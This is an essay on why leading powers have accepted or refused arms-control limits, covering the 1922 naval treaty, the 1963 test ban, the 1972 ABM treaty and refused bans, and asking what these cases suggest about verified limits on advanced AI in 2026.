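No AI company has yet had to accept or reject a detailed limit, but governments have accepted several on weapons in which they were ahead or could have pulled ahead. The United States signed treaties limiting battleships in 1922, nuclear tests in 1963 and missile defences in 1972.

### Advantage as a reason to sign

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer argues that governments often use arms control to compete. A treaty can postpone a contest until the leader is better prepared for it, or move the contest to weapons the leader is better at making. If this is right, we should expect some leaders to seek agreements.

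The rival still has to sign, and Maurer suggests several reasons why it might. Each side may gain a different advantage, so both can be right to sign. The two may also expect different things to happen later, in which case at least one will be disappointed. A government in political trouble may accept poor terms because a treaty is popular at home, and a government can also be tricked.

A leader benefits from keeping its position without paying for a race, even if treaties only record the existing balance of power, as critics argue.

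### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had the greatest capacity to build. It was working on ten battleships and six battlecruisers under a programme it had begun in 1916. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), President Wilson proposed more than 50 additional major warships in 1919, enough for the American fleet to surpass the British one.

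Japan could not have kept up with the United States in a naval race for long. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 55% of the American number and its economy at 18% of the American one. To maintain that ratio of ships, Japan would have had to spend about three times as large a share of its income as the United States. Its navy already took almost a third of the government's budget. Yamamoto Isoroku, a Japanese officer who had served in Washington, supported the treaty because he thought the Americans could outbuild Japan by far more than the treaty allowed them.

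American voters did not want to pay for such a fleet. The economy had fallen into a deep recession, and many people blamed the war on earlier arms races. Senator William Borah introduced a resolution calling for naval talks with Britain and Japan, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that this forced President Harding to act. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) concludes more generally that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to limit its weapons rather than creating it.

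Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing that Britain, Japan and the United States build no capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 existing or unfinished ones (The Spectator, 1921). Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10. The United States would scrap every capital ship it was building, including some that were already 60% to 80% complete (The Spectator, 1921).

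Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, provided the powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific bases. Hughes could therefore safely hold out for 60%, and he got it.

The final *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, once the navies had replaced their old ships. The American, British and Japanese limits, in the ratio 5:5:3, were 5% higher than Hughes had proposed because Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain received extra ships in return.

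In exchange for the ratio, the United States agreed not to fortify the Philippines or Guam any further. Maurer considers this a substantial advantage for Japan in Northeast Asia. An American naval critic went further in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), calling the argument over the ratio a "cloud of dust" that hid a Japanese victory. The telegrams show that Tokyo wanted the freeze on bases, although Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed the Pacific restrictions as well as the ratio. Many Japanese officers did resent the treaty, but the freeze was a concession that made the unequal division of tonnage acceptable to Tokyo.

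The treaty had no inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that espionage was enough to monitor battleships, which took years to build in well-known shipyards. Tonnage was harder for spies to check than the number of ships. Japan later built cruisers well above the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons each, though this kind of cheating changed the naval balance only slowly.

Competition moved to the ships the treaty restricted less. Most navies had filled their battleship allowance but had plenty of room for aircraft carriers, so they converted some unfinished hulls into carriers. Carriers later replaced battleships as the most important warships. A conference on smaller ships failed in 1927, but another in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It then refused anything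 less than equality with the United States and Britain, according to *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, and the system collapsed.

The United States gave up a naval lead it might not have pursued anyway, since Congress did not authorise a navy as large as the treaties allowed until 1934. But the treaty may have made a larger navy seem unnecessary, so the delay does not prove that Congress would have stopped the 1916 programme without the treaty. Britain accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford to stay ahead.

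### From Eisenhower's test-ban talks to the partial ban

In August 1956, President Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the United States could safely stop nuclear testing. The physicist I. I. Rabi had told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of American bomb scientists. But Strauss and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead.

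Rabi made a more detailed case in 1957. He argued that a test ban could preserve a weakness in Soviet hydrogen bombs that Soviet scientists seemed certain to discover and fix if they kept testing. The United States would almost certainly detect such tests. In April 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers agreed that a halt would leave the United States with a technical advantage for a few years "which will otherwise be lost". Officials who expected the American lead to shrink had earlier considered preventive war, but these scientists used the same expectation to argue for a treaty.

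Other experts were less sure. That March, a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily, according to a report published by the U.S. State Department.

Concern about fallout had meanwhile made testing unpopular. The three nuclear powers exploded 231 devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. An American test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. After a meeting on 26 April, Secretary of State Dulles wrote to Eisenhower that continued testing would bring slight military gains and larger political losses. Four outside advisers agreed, including Robert Lovett, who as defence secretary had dismissed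 the idea of a hydrogen bomb test ban in 1952.

Neither side stopped before it had finished its current work. Eisenhower complained that the Soviet announcement came straight after a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July Eisenhower was inclined to let his officials add any tests they really needed to the series then under way. An informal halt began that autumn, along with talks on a permanent ban.

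The talks stalled over underground tests. Scientists from both sides had concluded in Geneva that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT. The posts could identify 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, but some would look like earthquakes. The United States at first wanted 20 inspections a year to investigate suspicious events. It later asked for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not accept more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

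The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments became more interested in an agreement, and in August 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still argued that the United States could stay superior only by testing vigorously in every environment. They accepted the Limited Test Ban Treaty after Kennedy promised to continue testing underground and to improve monitoring. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests cost more, which was less of a problem for the United States, the richer country. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

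Kennedy also wanted to hold back countries that did not yet have the bomb, especially China. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The superpowers shared this interest, because a test ban would make it harder for newcomers to catch up with them. China and France refused to sign the treaty, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

### The ABM Treaty of 1972

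The Soviet Union was already building missile defences around Moscow when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, nevertheless expected American computers and electronics to produce a much better system than the Soviets could build. They proposed Safeguard, a network of 12 anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites.

Congress nearly stopped the American missile defence programme in August 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future, so they began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. The State Department also wanted strict limits, because it thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance. In April 1970, American negotiators proposed one or two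 sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

The Pentagon changed its position when the Senate seemed more willing to pay for defences around American missile silos. In 1971, it wanted four American sites for each Soviet one. It later proposed thousands of small interceptors for the United States while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal limits. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, which a later agreement cut to one.

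The Pentagon still protected much of its technical lead. The treaty permitted some testing and allowed research on more advanced systems to continue. It also let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake, a clause the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. A complete ban on testing and deployment would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating because they wanted to be able to build a larger system later.

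Maurer argues that the agreement was possible because its American supporters were thinking about different time frames. Those who thought missile defence was dangerous got limits immediately, while those who wanted superiority expected a better chance to achieve it later. Both groups got some of what they wanted, as the United States shut down its only missile defence site in 1976 but left the treaty in 2002 to build new defences.

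Nixon accepted limits on missile defences but refused to ban MIRVs in the same negotiations. He had a technical lead over his rival in both weapons, and outside monitoring could have checked a limit on either. But Congress was paying for MIRVs and they were almost ready, while missile defences had barely survived a vote and might not have worked. The comparison suggests that leaders are more willing to trade away a weapon they may not get to build, though the armed forces also expected one of the two weapons to be more useful than the other.

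### Trump and nuclear inspections in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. President Trump said he wanted a new agreement that also included China.

He discussed one in an interview with Fox News on 18 November, according to Channel Five (2026), a Russian broadcaster. Asked about mutual inspections of nuclear sites in the United States, Russia and China, he said they would be fine if the three countries agreed on cuts. He thought it would be difficult to give up 2,000 American warheads even then. The Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) reports that he also said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons and that he wished Russia and China would stop building more. The next day, in Shenzhen, he rejected any regulation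 that would control or stifle AI.

The two positions are compatible if Trump expects different things from the two technologies. A nuclear arsenal costs money without earning any, and having more warheads than Russia would not permanently settle the US rivalry with it. He has described AI as a source of prosperity and a race with one winner. His willingness to consider nuclear inspections suggests he does not object to inspectors on principle, though he may still think they would learn too much in an AI laboratory.

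A remark in an interview also commits a leader to much less than a treaty does. Fakti's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China* found no agreed inspections and no timetable for negotiating them, and China had denied reports of talks about visits to nuclear sites. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600. If the United States gave up 2,000, it would still have about five times as many as China has now. China has little reason to accept a limit that preserves such a gap, and inspections might show a stronger rival where China's weapons are. Trump may therefore never have to decide whether to accept inspections in the United States.

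### Accepted and refused limits

The table compares the limits the United States accepted with some that it refused or never offered.

| Limit | Result | American lead and how long officials expected it to last | Monitoring from outside | Could the sides divide the prize? | American support for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Accepted | Large in building capacity; lasting only if Congress paid | Easy to count ships | Yes, by tonnage | Strong among voters and in Congress |
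| Hydrogen bomb tests, 1952 | Refused; no offer made | First device nearly ready; length uncertain | Easy | No; either could have the bomb after testing | A few advisers |
| Tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Accepted | Better weapons; a few years, by a 1958 estimate | Mostly easy | Not needed; both could test underground | Strong after concessions to the military |
| Underground tests, 1963 | No agreement | The same | Hard for small tests | Yes, by size or number of tests | Divided |
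| MIRVs, 1970 | Refused in effect | Large; at least several years | Easy for flight tests, hard for deployed warheads | Yes, by number of missiles | Strong in the Senate, weak in the Pentagon |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Accepted | Better technology but no working site; possibly long | Fairly easy | Yes, by number of sites | Strong, because Congress doubted the weapon |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | No verified limit offered | Months or years, depending on the measure | Hard | Disputed | Some companies and legislators; the president opposed |

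Outside monitoring could check all three limits that the United States accepted. It could also have checked the bans it refused on hydrogen bomb tests and MIRV flight tests, so easy monitoring was not enough to bring about agreement. The size of the American lead also does not distinguish the limits it accepted from those it refused. Being able to divide the weapons helped in 1922 and 1972, but was not enough to secure a MIRV ban.

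How much the leader had to give up fits the results better. In 1922 and 1972, Congress might not have paid for the weapons anyway, and in 1963 the military could keep testing nuclear weapons underground. These treaties are weak evidence that a leader will give up an advantage it is able and eager to use. They show that it may trade a doubtful advantage for a reliable limit on its rival. In AI, private investors pay for much of the race, so Congress cannot stop it just by withholding money.

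### Why the comparison proves little

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of monitoring, domestic support and the other conditions, particularly when several changed together. The cases are also not independent, because officials learned from earlier talks and some took part in more than one. The United States is the leader in every row of the table. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, but the table would need many more such cases to show whether other leaders behave differently.

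The entries also depend on hindsight. A historian may call a limit easy to monitor because a treaty worked, or say it had strong domestic support because the Senate approved it. Kennedy's support in the Senate was much less certain before he made promises to the Joint Chiefs. A fairer comparison would use only what officials believed before they decided.

Missing cases could change the result even more. Suppose leaders had 50 chances to limit weapons that were easy to monitor, and they agreed ten times, openly rejected five offers, and never made an offer in the other 35 cases. A historian who counted only recorded offers would find that leaders accepted two-thirds of them, though they had agreed to limits in only one-fifth of all cases. The idea of a hydrogen bomb test ban could easily have disappeared from the record, since Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

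Nobody can observe what would have happened if a leader had made the opposite choice. A MIRV ban might have prevented years of competition, or it might have collapsed after a few months. Without the Washington treaty, a ruinous naval race might have followed, or Congress might have cancelled the ships.
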